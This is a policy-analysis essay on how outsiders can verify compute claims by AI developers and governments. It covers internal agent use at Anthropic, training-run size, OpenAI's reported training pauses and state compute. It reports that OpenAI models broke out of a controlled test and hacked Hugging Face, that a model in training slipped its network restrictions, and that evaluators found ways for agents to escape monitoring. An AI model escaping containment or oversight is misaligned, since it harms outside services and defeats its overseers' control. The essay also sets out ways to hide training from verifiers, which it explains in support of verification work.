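
Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The number of chips then depends on how much the model writes per decision and how fast a chip writes:

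| Tokens written per decision | At 1,000 tokens per second per chip | At 100 tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 370 chips | About 3,700 chips |
| 10,000 | About 3,700 chips | About 37,000 chips |

The token and speed figures are guesses, and the table leaves out the compute used for reading. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, although the software can store most of the intermediate results. Three of the four cells are about 3,700 chips or fewer, so the assumption of 0.1 to 1 chip per agent doesn't look obviously too low.

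The other check gives the opposite result. The Next Web describes an experiment in which nine research agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that would be 15 chips per agent. Thirty thousand such agents would occupy 450,000 chips, a large part of any fleet.

I would not apply that figure directly.

The bill may well have covered the research agents' experiments as well as their own inference, and it may have used customer prices. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, so $22 at customer prices would cost the company a little over $3, enough to run roughly two chips for an hour. At two chips per agent, the agents would use about 60,000 chips, or 6% of a 1-gigawatt fleet. That is twice the upper end of the earlier range but still far below the error in the total.

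The experiment also shows why a narrow definition of internal use can mislead. An agent that runs on a tenth of a chip can start a training job on a thousand chips. In the accounts, that job counts as research, even though an agent started it.

#### Why a small share can matter

At a 3% share, 30,000 agents working around the clock put in about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. Nobody knows how much an agent's hour is worth compared with a person's, and Anthropic's staff still review and direct much of the work. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth of a person's, the agents would do the work of about 12,600 people, still a very large research staff for one company.

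Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet if the agents had each used one chip throughout the first half of 2026, they would explain only about 4% of the increase in Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use compared with the first half of 2025.

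Using AI to gain power would take even less compute. Company leaders who wanted a thousand agents to spread propaganda or plant hidden loyalties in other systems would need between 100 and 1,000 chips, which would draw at most 1 megawatt, or 0.1% of the power of a 1-gigawatt fleet. No estimate of total compute will be accurate enough to reveal a use that small. A rule that limited internal use by its share of compute could in principle miss the uses its drafters most feared.

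### When internal use would show

Internal inference would be detectable if it exceeded the error in the subtraction. In the example above, that error was $1.15 billion over half a year, or about 180,000 chips running continuously.

At one chip per agent, 180,000 chips could run 180,000 agents, six times the number Anthropic reported. At a tenth of a chip per agent, they could run 1.8 million. It is not absurd to think Anthropic could run that many in a few years. Its reported agent use grew very quickly from a curiosity to 30,000 agents at a time, but its total compute is also growing fast, and the error in the estimate grows with the total. Internal use will become visible only if it grows faster than the company's other uses of compute.

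It could also show up with the same number of agents if each one used more compute. Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and a developer can run many attempts at the same problem in parallel and keep the best. At six chips per agent, 30,000 agents would use the same 180,000 chips. An organisation working on a few very hard problems, such as finding flaws in other people's software, might have good reason to use that much.

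Heavy internal use would be easiest to detect if a company withheld a large part of its capacity from customers. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds the compute it has, so it gives up sales when it uses chips itself. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. At that ratio, using 180,000 chips to serve customers could have brought in nearly $8 billion, about half of its actual revenue. If it withheld that many, customers would notice tighter usage limits, and investors would see capacity growing much faster than sales.

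Sales growth can slow for reasons other than a company keeping more compute for itself. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion from January to March 2026, $11.6 billion over the next three months and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which relied on press reports for the last figure. Mowshowitz offers more ordinary explanations for the slowdown, including stronger competition, customers who disliked some of the models, and a possible summer lull. Third-quarter compute spending would help show whether Anthropic had instead kept more compute for itself, but the company had not reported that figure when it filed.

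### Telling staff from customers

A meter or sensor on a chip cannot distinguish employee use from customer use, because the chip does the same arithmetic for both. The developer loads the same model with the same software, and may use the same servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a chip's location there doesn't show who is using it either.

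The difference is in the records that the developer keeps about each request:

| Record | Request from a customer | Request from inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Account identifier | A customer's account, or one belonging to a cloud company that resells the model | An employee's account, or one that the company created for its own software |
| Access log | Usually arrives from outside the company's network | Usually arrives from the company's own systems |
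| Billing | An invoice by the token, or a subscription | No invoice, though perhaps a charge to a team's budget |
| Agent monitoring | Depends on the product | At Anthropic, a check on every action before the agent takes it |

With these records, a verifier could do the subtraction in tokens, where the errors are much smaller:

internal tokens = tokens processed − tokens billed − tokens used by free accounts and subscribers

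Suppose a company's servers processed 1,000 trillion tokens in a month. Invoices account for 900 trillion, and free accounts and subscribers for 80 trillion. The other 20 trillion, or 2%, came from inside the company. If each count were accurate to one part in a thousand, the internal figure would be accurate to within about 1.3 trillion tokens. An estimate of the company's chips would be too imprecise to detect that 2%.

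Those 20 trillion tokens would include staff use of agents, safety tests, synthetic data and the practice attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning. To separate these uses, the verifier would need to know which team or job sent each request. Anthropic evidently has much of this information, since it can count its agents and says it screens all their actions. Mint reports that the company also runs a slower monitoring system that flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those go to people.

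The company under examination owns all these records and could change them. It could also run a copy of the model on research chips, outside the system that keeps the logs, or set up an affiliate and bill it like any other customer. The affiliate's tokens would then be counted as customer use, and the verifier would have to notice that the customer was not independent. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, because companies inflate their sales by selling to firms they control.

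Large customers and cloud providers hold some of the evidence. A verifier could compare customers' invoices with the developer's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill the people who use Claude through their clouds, though Epoch AI estimates that this use took only about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. For the rest, a verifier needs access to the company. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. That access would be enough to get the token count, if the evaluators asked for it and could publish the result.

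### Publishing the split

Companies could make much of this estimating unnecessary by publishing how they divide their compute. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other leading developers to release measurements like its own. Anthropic's measurements include the share of its research compute that went to safety work, which was 6% in the July sample week. That figure is conservative because the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

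When Anthropic published the 6% in September, outsiders could not convert it into chips or money because they did not have a total. The October filing allows a rough estimate. If research compute in that week cost as much as the weekly average of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, safety work received about $14 million. The real amount was probably higher, because Anthropic's spending was rising. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first.

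In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues say companies should publish much more about how far they have automated their own research. They expect objections that disclosure would help commercial rivals and China. They answer that the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical trends, and that the public interest in how much research a company has automated outweighs its commercial concerns. They would make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

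The share of compute used for training could hint at the timing of a developer's next model, as its chip bookings could, so companies have a reasonable case for publishing that share late or not at all. The share used for internal inference reveals less about the next model, although it shows rivals how much a company relies on its own agents. Anthropic has also had to publish its cost of serving customers, which used to be among the figures analysts most wanted. It withheld how it divides shared compute between categories, its mix of chips and its capacity in gigawatts.

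Even so, Fist and colleagues oppose a law that would force companies to publish this information. They want legal duties to cover risk management instead. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would extend incident reports to models that a company uses only internally. As they describe the two bills, neither would require a company to state how many chip-hours it uses for itself.

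That choice could undermine another of their proposals. In a longer report for the Institute for Progress, they suggest that if automated research became dangerous enough, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers, new applications or safety work. A government would need to know how a company divided its compute before and after the change. If the only figures were voluntary and each company drew its own line between research and inference, a developer could appear to comply by relabelling its practice attempts for reinforcement learning as inference.

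Companies would first need a common definition of internal inference, and they should probably report its share of compute alongside a count of agents or tokens. A company with a million chips that reported only "3% of compute" could be running 30,000 agents, but most readers would assume the amount was negligible.

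## Checking claims about training size and training pauses

A frontier training run uses far more compute than the 30,000 agents that Anthropic counted, so outsiders have a better chance of estimating its size. A claim that training has stopped is harder to check, because developers usually switch the chips to other work.

### Estimating a run from outside

Outsiders can start from the chips or from the model. The first method multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the earlier examples. The second needs the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

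training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 is a rare case where both methods work, because Meta published the details. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites the same total from Meta's report, along with 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need 67 days. Finishing in a month would have required about 90% utilisation, which large training runs don't reach, so a claim to have done so would have looked false.

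Most leading developers keep the number of parameters secret, so outsiders look for hints such as price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $5 for GPT-4o, a difference that *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes on the model, attributes to its size. But prices also include a profit margin, and some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token, so putting the trillion into the formula would make the answer about 31 times too high.

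Test scores can also hint at how much compute was used to train a model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow compared eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to see how scores rise with compute, and found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. Estimating compute from scores works only while developers use similar methods.

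### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend, just for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

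Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in method. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New ways of training models to reason then made extra post-training very productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

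The argument is plausible, but the numbers are imprecise. According to the same article's notes, GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4, which could be more than twice the figure in the illustration. If the estimate for each model could be wrong by a factor of three, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of nine. An error that large could reverse the ranking if the real gap was twofold, but not if it was tenfold.

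The comparison also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs, and thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, a regulator could reasonably add part of that model's compute too. People who accept the same estimate can still disagree about what it means. The smaller run seemed to support headlines declaring that scaling was dead, while Epoch AI expected the next generation to exceed GPT-4.5 in training compute once OpenAI had learned to use more post-training.

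OpenAI could have settled the narrow question of whether GPT-5 used more training compute than GPT-4.5 by publishing the parameters used per token and the tokens processed for each model, plus the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Records from its compute providers would have been more independent evidence. If they showed that the jobs behind GPT-5 used more chip-hours than those behind GPT-4.5, Epoch AI would have been wrong, though someone would first have had to work out which jobs belonged to which model. Chip counts and satellite images could not have settled the question. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a verifier who knew that OpenAI had one would have learned only that it had enough capacity for either run to be large.

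#### Proving the size of a run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the compute thresholds in current rules rest on developers' own reports, because no technical check of training claims exists. They propose one that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting model and a private description of its design.
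2. During training, its chips publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device belonging to the auditor records hashes of the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer runs each one again and proves that the result matches all the hashes.

A developer could use this to prove that a run stayed under a limit without revealing the model. Earlier work estimated that such proofs would add about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of that by checking samples, and estimate that the developer would pay an extra 2–10% of the cost of a $100 million run. They have not built the system, and think a usable proof of concept would take about three years. The design covers only pre-training of models that use all their parameters for each token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which OpenAI said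 it had paused in August.

### What OpenAI said it had paused

OpenAI's pauses followed two incidents. In July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The company's statements covered different kinds of work:

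| What stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After July: running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | Other work | Job by job, under new controls |
| After July: reinforcement learning on the latest models "intended for deployment" | Smaller-scale training and tests | After two weeks, with no dates given |
| After July: the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | August 28 |
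| September: work with the most capable models, described below | ChatGPT and other public services | October 1 |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, except for the restart date in the third row, which comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two weeks later. The two posts don't quite match on whether the large run had begun before the pause. In August, the company described the run as "planned" and on hold, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". If the run had already begun, rather than only being delayed, its records should show where it stopped.

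Taken literally, the phrase "intended for deployment" could also exclude research models from the two-week pause. OpenAI has disclosed that in May and June it began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release, and one of these drove the attack on Hugging Face. The limits on code and internet tools may still have stopped much of these models' training. OpenAI hasn't made clear which runs it counted.

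The September pause was broader, and its scope is less clear. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI decided to halt the rest of its "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" on its strongest models. The words "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. The Russian site iXBT, in *OpenAI приостановила обучение своих самых мощных моделей* (2026), took the narrower view that the pause covered only work with outside tools. OpenAI's later announcement that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" fits that view better. Ordinary pre-training, in which a model is trained on stored text without using tools, may never have stopped.

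The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. But the company first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause was probably shorter. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks after training resumed, the company's latest public statement was that it had stopped.

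### Who checked

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked either pause. The company told the American government in August that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but that does not mean the government verified the delay.

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, each had one researcher inside OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and some staff. The two-week pause almost certainly overlapped with their visit, which put them in a position to look into it, but they were studying the company's system for monitoring its agents, as described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found ways for agents to escape that monitoring.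 OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI agreed to more outside access in November, when it signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's work will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI held back that kind of run in August, so METR might be able to see whether a future pause took place. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will have records of interventions in training. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Neither group's assignment, as reported, includes checking a pause.

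OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) still lists pausing internal training among the ways the company controls the pace of development. It names OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as the bodies that may review the company's decisions.

### What the evidence would have shown

There is no sign that OpenAI broke its word. But most of the evidence that outsiders could collect would look the same if it had:

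| Evidence | If OpenAI paused as it said | If it had secretly continued |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership | Same chips | Same chips |
| Satellite images | Same buildings and cooling | Same buildings and cooling |
| Electricity totals | Little change if the chips got other work | Little change |
| Fast power readings | Possibly the rhythm of permitted training | Possibly the same rhythm |
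| Provider's bills | Same chip-hours, if OpenAI rents by the month or year | Same chip-hours |
| Records of particular jobs | A gap in the runs that OpenAI paused | No gap, unless someone forged the records |

OpenAI had good reasons to keep the chips busy. If the pause freed 100,000 H100s for two weeks, leaving them idle would have wasted about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. Customers and other research projects could have used them. The pause also created work that needed compute. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

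The freed chips would also be hard to see in company totals. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 differed by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the whole group in this example. Fast power readings would be more useful because they can reveal the kind of work the chips are doing. But they would not show whose model was training or whether OpenAI had exempted it, and much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary inference.

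Job records provide direct evidence about the size of a training run and any pauses in it. The software that assigns work to chips normally logs when each job started and stopped and how many chips it used. A long training run also saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, so a two-week pause would leave a two-week gap between copies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so OpenAI may soon have better records. Those documents could give a verifier a list of runs to compare with the logs.

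The developer owns the logs and could edit them. A verifier could make that harder by asking for a hash of the latest saved model when the pause begins. After the restart, the verifier would re-run a short stretch of training in a secure facility and check that it started from the saved model. A developer that had secretly kept training for two weeks would have to throw the progress away or keep it in a separate copy. To rule out a separate copy, the verifier would also have to account for the other jobs on the chips, including those on models the developer did not intend to release.

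ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over its handling of these incidents. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to give the state training records that no assessor has seen, though they might not become public.

#### Shutting down a whole site

Outsiders could check a promise to switch off a data center much more easily. A site with 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, and a fall to almost nothing would be obvious in a utility's readings, even ones taken every few minutes. Metering would also have to cover any on-site generators. Cutting power to the chips would rule out the hidden work that might still be possible if they were left on but idle.

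A shutdown would cost the developer everything the chips could have earned, which was $67 million in the example above. It would also show only that nothing ran at that site, and the developer could move its training elsewhere without breaking its promise.

### Why thresholds weaken

OpenAI kept smaller training runs going during the August pause. How much that matters depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Older research estimated that it falls by a factor of about three a year. One 2025 estimate of "catch-up" progress, the drop in compute a later model needs to match an earlier leading one, was a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

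The figures measure different things. The older work measured how quickly better methods cut the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy. A later developer can also benefit from reasoning methods, better data and the published output of stronger models. Some of these savings may happen only once. If compute needs fell 60-fold every year, a run that takes 32,000 H100s today would need only nine in two years, which is hard to believe.

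Even one year makes a large difference. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, California's threshold, and assumes 90-day runs at 40% utilisation. The last column is for the earlier operator with 100,000 H100s, and shows how much of its computing time a verifier would have to explain to rule out such a run:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after one year | H100s needed | Chip-hours to explain |
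|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 68% |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 89% |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 98% |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 | 99.5% |

If the compute needed for the run fell threefold a year, the run would shrink in 13 months to about 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. If it fell 16-fold a year, that would take five months. Regulators can lower the threshold as needs fall, but at 60-fold a year, even a threshold revised every three months would be nearly three times too high by the time of each revision. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers, most of them harmless.

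If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at coding and search.

Whether this ruins a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to keep a capability out of everyone's reach has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability. Catch-up savings matter less if the aim is to stop anyone from secretly taking the lead, because a secret leader has nobody to copy. The size of the final training run is still a poor guide to how much compute a leader uses. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. OpenAI's total research compute was growing quickly over the same period. A secret leader would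 probably need many experiments even if its final run were small, so a limit on all of an organisation's unexplained compute should weaken more slowly than a limit on single runs.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also stay under a per-site limit by spreading a training run over several sites. OpenAI has trained this way for ordinary reasons. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the company used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5 because the compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

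The main obstacle is the connection between sites. A model the size of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line needs 65 seconds to send. If sites exchanged a full set of updates after every step, and a step took ten seconds, they would spend most of their time waiting. Each site can instead train its own copy and combine results with the others less often. Doing so every 100 steps would add only about 6.5% to the time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, but a developer who wanted to hide a run might accept that.

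Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because many small sites could run the model and send the text of its attempts to one larger site that updates the model. The small sites would only need a new copy of the model from time to time.

If the 32,000-chip run were split equally among four sites, each would have 8,000 H100s and draw about 8 megawatts, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Each would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a quarter of California's threshold. An inspector at one site might recognise training from its power readings but could not tell whether it was a complete small run or part of a larger one.

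Scher and Thiergart think that a treaty banning large runs would push violators towards this kind of training, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. A registry counts an owner's chips wherever they are, so splitting them among several small sites doesn't change the company's total. If the chips belong to different compute providers, a verifier would need records from all of them.

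Traffic between the sites could also reveal a training run. Hundreds of gigabytes moving between the same buildings every 15 minutes would stand out to whoever runs the network, though backing up data to several sites can produce similar traffic. Checking a pause is difficult for the same reason as checking a run's size. OpenAI uses data centers that belong to several companies, so a meter at its site in Abilene, Texas, could show training stopping there but would miss the same job restarting in another state.

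## Checking governments' statements

Governments run AI on their own computers and in data centers owned by companies. But a government can classify the evidence and write the rules for whoever checks it.

### Where governments keep their compute

National laboratories own some of the largest government computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States does not have to test them with explosions. Its chips, about 44,000 from AMD, are each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work and could also train a language model. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, agreed in 2025 to run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

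Much other government computing has moved to commercial clouds. The federal Cloud First initiative encouraged agencies to stop maintaining their own servers (WTOP News, *America 250*, 2026). For secret work, cloud companies run separate regions, groups of data centers that are cut off from the public internet. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, announced such an environment, built with Amazon, for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes weapon designs (NNSA, 2026). Amazon also launched a Secret cloud for industry's classified work (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, 2026).

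The armed forces use a similar mix. *US Defense Department signs contracts with Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports new deals to bring AI into classified military networks. The specialist cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers accredited for the most sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The service will include training and fine-tuning models (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*).

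A classified AI system may run on chips that a cloud company bought and that an agency uses through a contractor.

### Testing three statements

#### Britain's research computers

In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, with an official speed of 21 exaflops (21 × 10^18 operations per second). It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a processor much like an H100. If each ran at 10^15 operations per second, together they would reach about 5.4 exaflops, a quarter of the official figure.

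Both figures are right. The official one assumes 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, which can double it again. The project's cost of about £225 million, or £41,000 per chip, is also believable because it includes the rest of the machine and its building.

The government has also promised to expand its public AI research computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents and need roughly 100 megawatts, so outsiders could watch for the purchases, building work and grid connection. They would have to ask how the government measures computing, because newer chips also support 4-bit numbers, and quoting their 4-bit speed could double the total again without adding any chips.

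#### El Capitan

The US Department of Energy announced the contract for El Capitan, worth about $600 million, in 2019. In 2024 the machine entered TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in first place, with a measured power draw of just under 30 megawatts. That is about 670 watts per chip, which is plausible for the computer alone, excluding the rest of the building. The contract's value, the chips and the power draw all support the official account of the machine's size.

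Compute estimates do not help check the official account of El Capitan's purpose. At 40% utilisation, the machine could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 66 days. Nothing suggests that the laboratory has used it to train such a model, but only its job logs could confirm that.

The ranking is also voluntary. Chinese laboratories stopped submitting their fastest machines around 2021, although outside experts believe China has at least two that would have ranked near the top.

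#### Models and classified data

In 2026 an American defence official said the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, models in classified settings were allowed to read such data but not to be trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centers, after a trial with unclassified data.

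Compute records cannot show whether a model has already learned from secret files, because adjusting an existing model takes little computation. By the earlier formula, training a model the size of Llama 3.1 on a billion tokens of intelligence reports, about 750 million words, takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A hundred H100s could do that in about 17 hours.

Budgets are an equally poor guide to how much AI a government uses. Konkel reports that Amazon has offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. At $2 per chip-hour, the credits would pay for about 57,000 H100s for a year if the agencies spent them only on AI chips. But the agencies will probably use much of the money for storage and ordinary software, and they also have budgets of their own, so the offer sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on their AI use.

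#### A small use that matters

Records of chips, money, buildings and power are good evidence of how much compute a government has, where it is and how fast it is growing. They do not show which model ran, for what purpose or on whose data. For example, a government that used a model to read 1,000 tokens a day of messages from each of 100 million people would need to process 100 billion tokens a day. At the illustrative speed used earlier, 1,000 tokens a second per chip, that would take about 1,200 chips. They would draw little more than a megawatt, far too little for anyone to notice from outside.

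### When the suspect keeps the records

A company that files false figures may face a government investigation. If the government files them, the investigator may work for the suspect.

A government that runs the chip registry can leave its own chips out, and spot checks of the listed chips would not find them. A government that approves electricity meters can exempt military sites, as the EU's energy scheme exempts data centers that serve only defence. A government can also classify a cloud provider's report and order the provider not to disclose it.

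Providers also have commercial reasons to stay silent. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any purpose that complied with American law, but Anthropic refused to remove restrictions meant to prevent their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and blocked its use in military contracts, according to The Tech Portal. A cloud company that earns money from classified work would have to consider the possibility of a similar response before publicly contradicting the government.

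International agreements do not automatically provide a way to check governments' statements. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement at home. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the two countries lead an agreement under which each can verify the other independently. The governing council would begin with those two members because the paper considers them the main powers in AI. This would give each government a strong check on its main rival, but everyone else, including the two countries' own citizens, would depend on what those governments chose to reveal.

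Some governments have less control over the data centers on their own territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and reported that American companies operate 48% of them. The American government might have legal authority over those companies and therefore their records. That would make it harder for the host governments to hide work there, but it would not provide a check on the American government.

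### Sources the government controls less

The best evidence about a government comes from people it cannot order to keep quiet.

The United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for its most advanced chips and largely on South Korean companies for the memory those chips use, so records of American purchases exist abroad. Those suppliers also depend on American customers and American military protection, which gives them little reason to publish anything that would embarrass the United States. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and domestic factories make them, so foreign records cover only the chips that China imports, and they miss many of the smuggled ones.

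**Other states' satellites.** Satellites can take pictures of a country without its permission. Aircraft would produce much sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this weakens the method against states, which they consider the most likely to run large hidden sites. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's remote monitoring, which was mainly by satellite. A treaty on AI could include the same promise, though it would not help find a data center inside a mountain.

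A local electricity company might notice a large new customer even if the customer's name was secret. But the government could order the company not to talk, or it could generate its own power on a military base.

A legislature that approves spending can ask what the money was used for. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget but not the individual items. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see more but cannot share it with the public. In a one-party state, the legislature provides little independent check.

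Outside researchers could make more use of procurement notices. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, mentions that acquaintances of its author built a tool for searching Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's compute. Agencies usually don't list secret purchases on such sites, however. Researchers can also compare announced government projects with satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists did for commercial projects. But as Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it.

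#### Can a classified programme buy chips unseen?

Advocates of chip tracking argue that secrecy is of limited help to a government, because a classified program needs chips from the same few factories as everyone else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, because covert AI projects are expensive, intelligence agencies could look for payments for chips, raw materials and other data center components. They think agencies could start doing this within a year.

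A government that cannot make its own chips would struggle to acquire millions of them unnoticed, but acquiring enough for a single cluster would be much easier to hide.

Tracing chips usually ends at the company that bought them, and for classified clouds that company is Amazon, Microsoft or CoreWeave. If a cloud company installed 32,000 chips in a secret region, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, outside estimates would count them among its other chips. A government could also take over chips that were already installed, by contract or under emergency powers, which would leave no new purchase to trace.

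So the chips are traceable, but their user often isn't.

### Asking the people who know

A large secret project needs staff, who may reveal it. Baker and colleagues list six approaches to verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These three could work without new hardware, and in principle each can help with every question a verifier has, from false declarations to hidden data centers.

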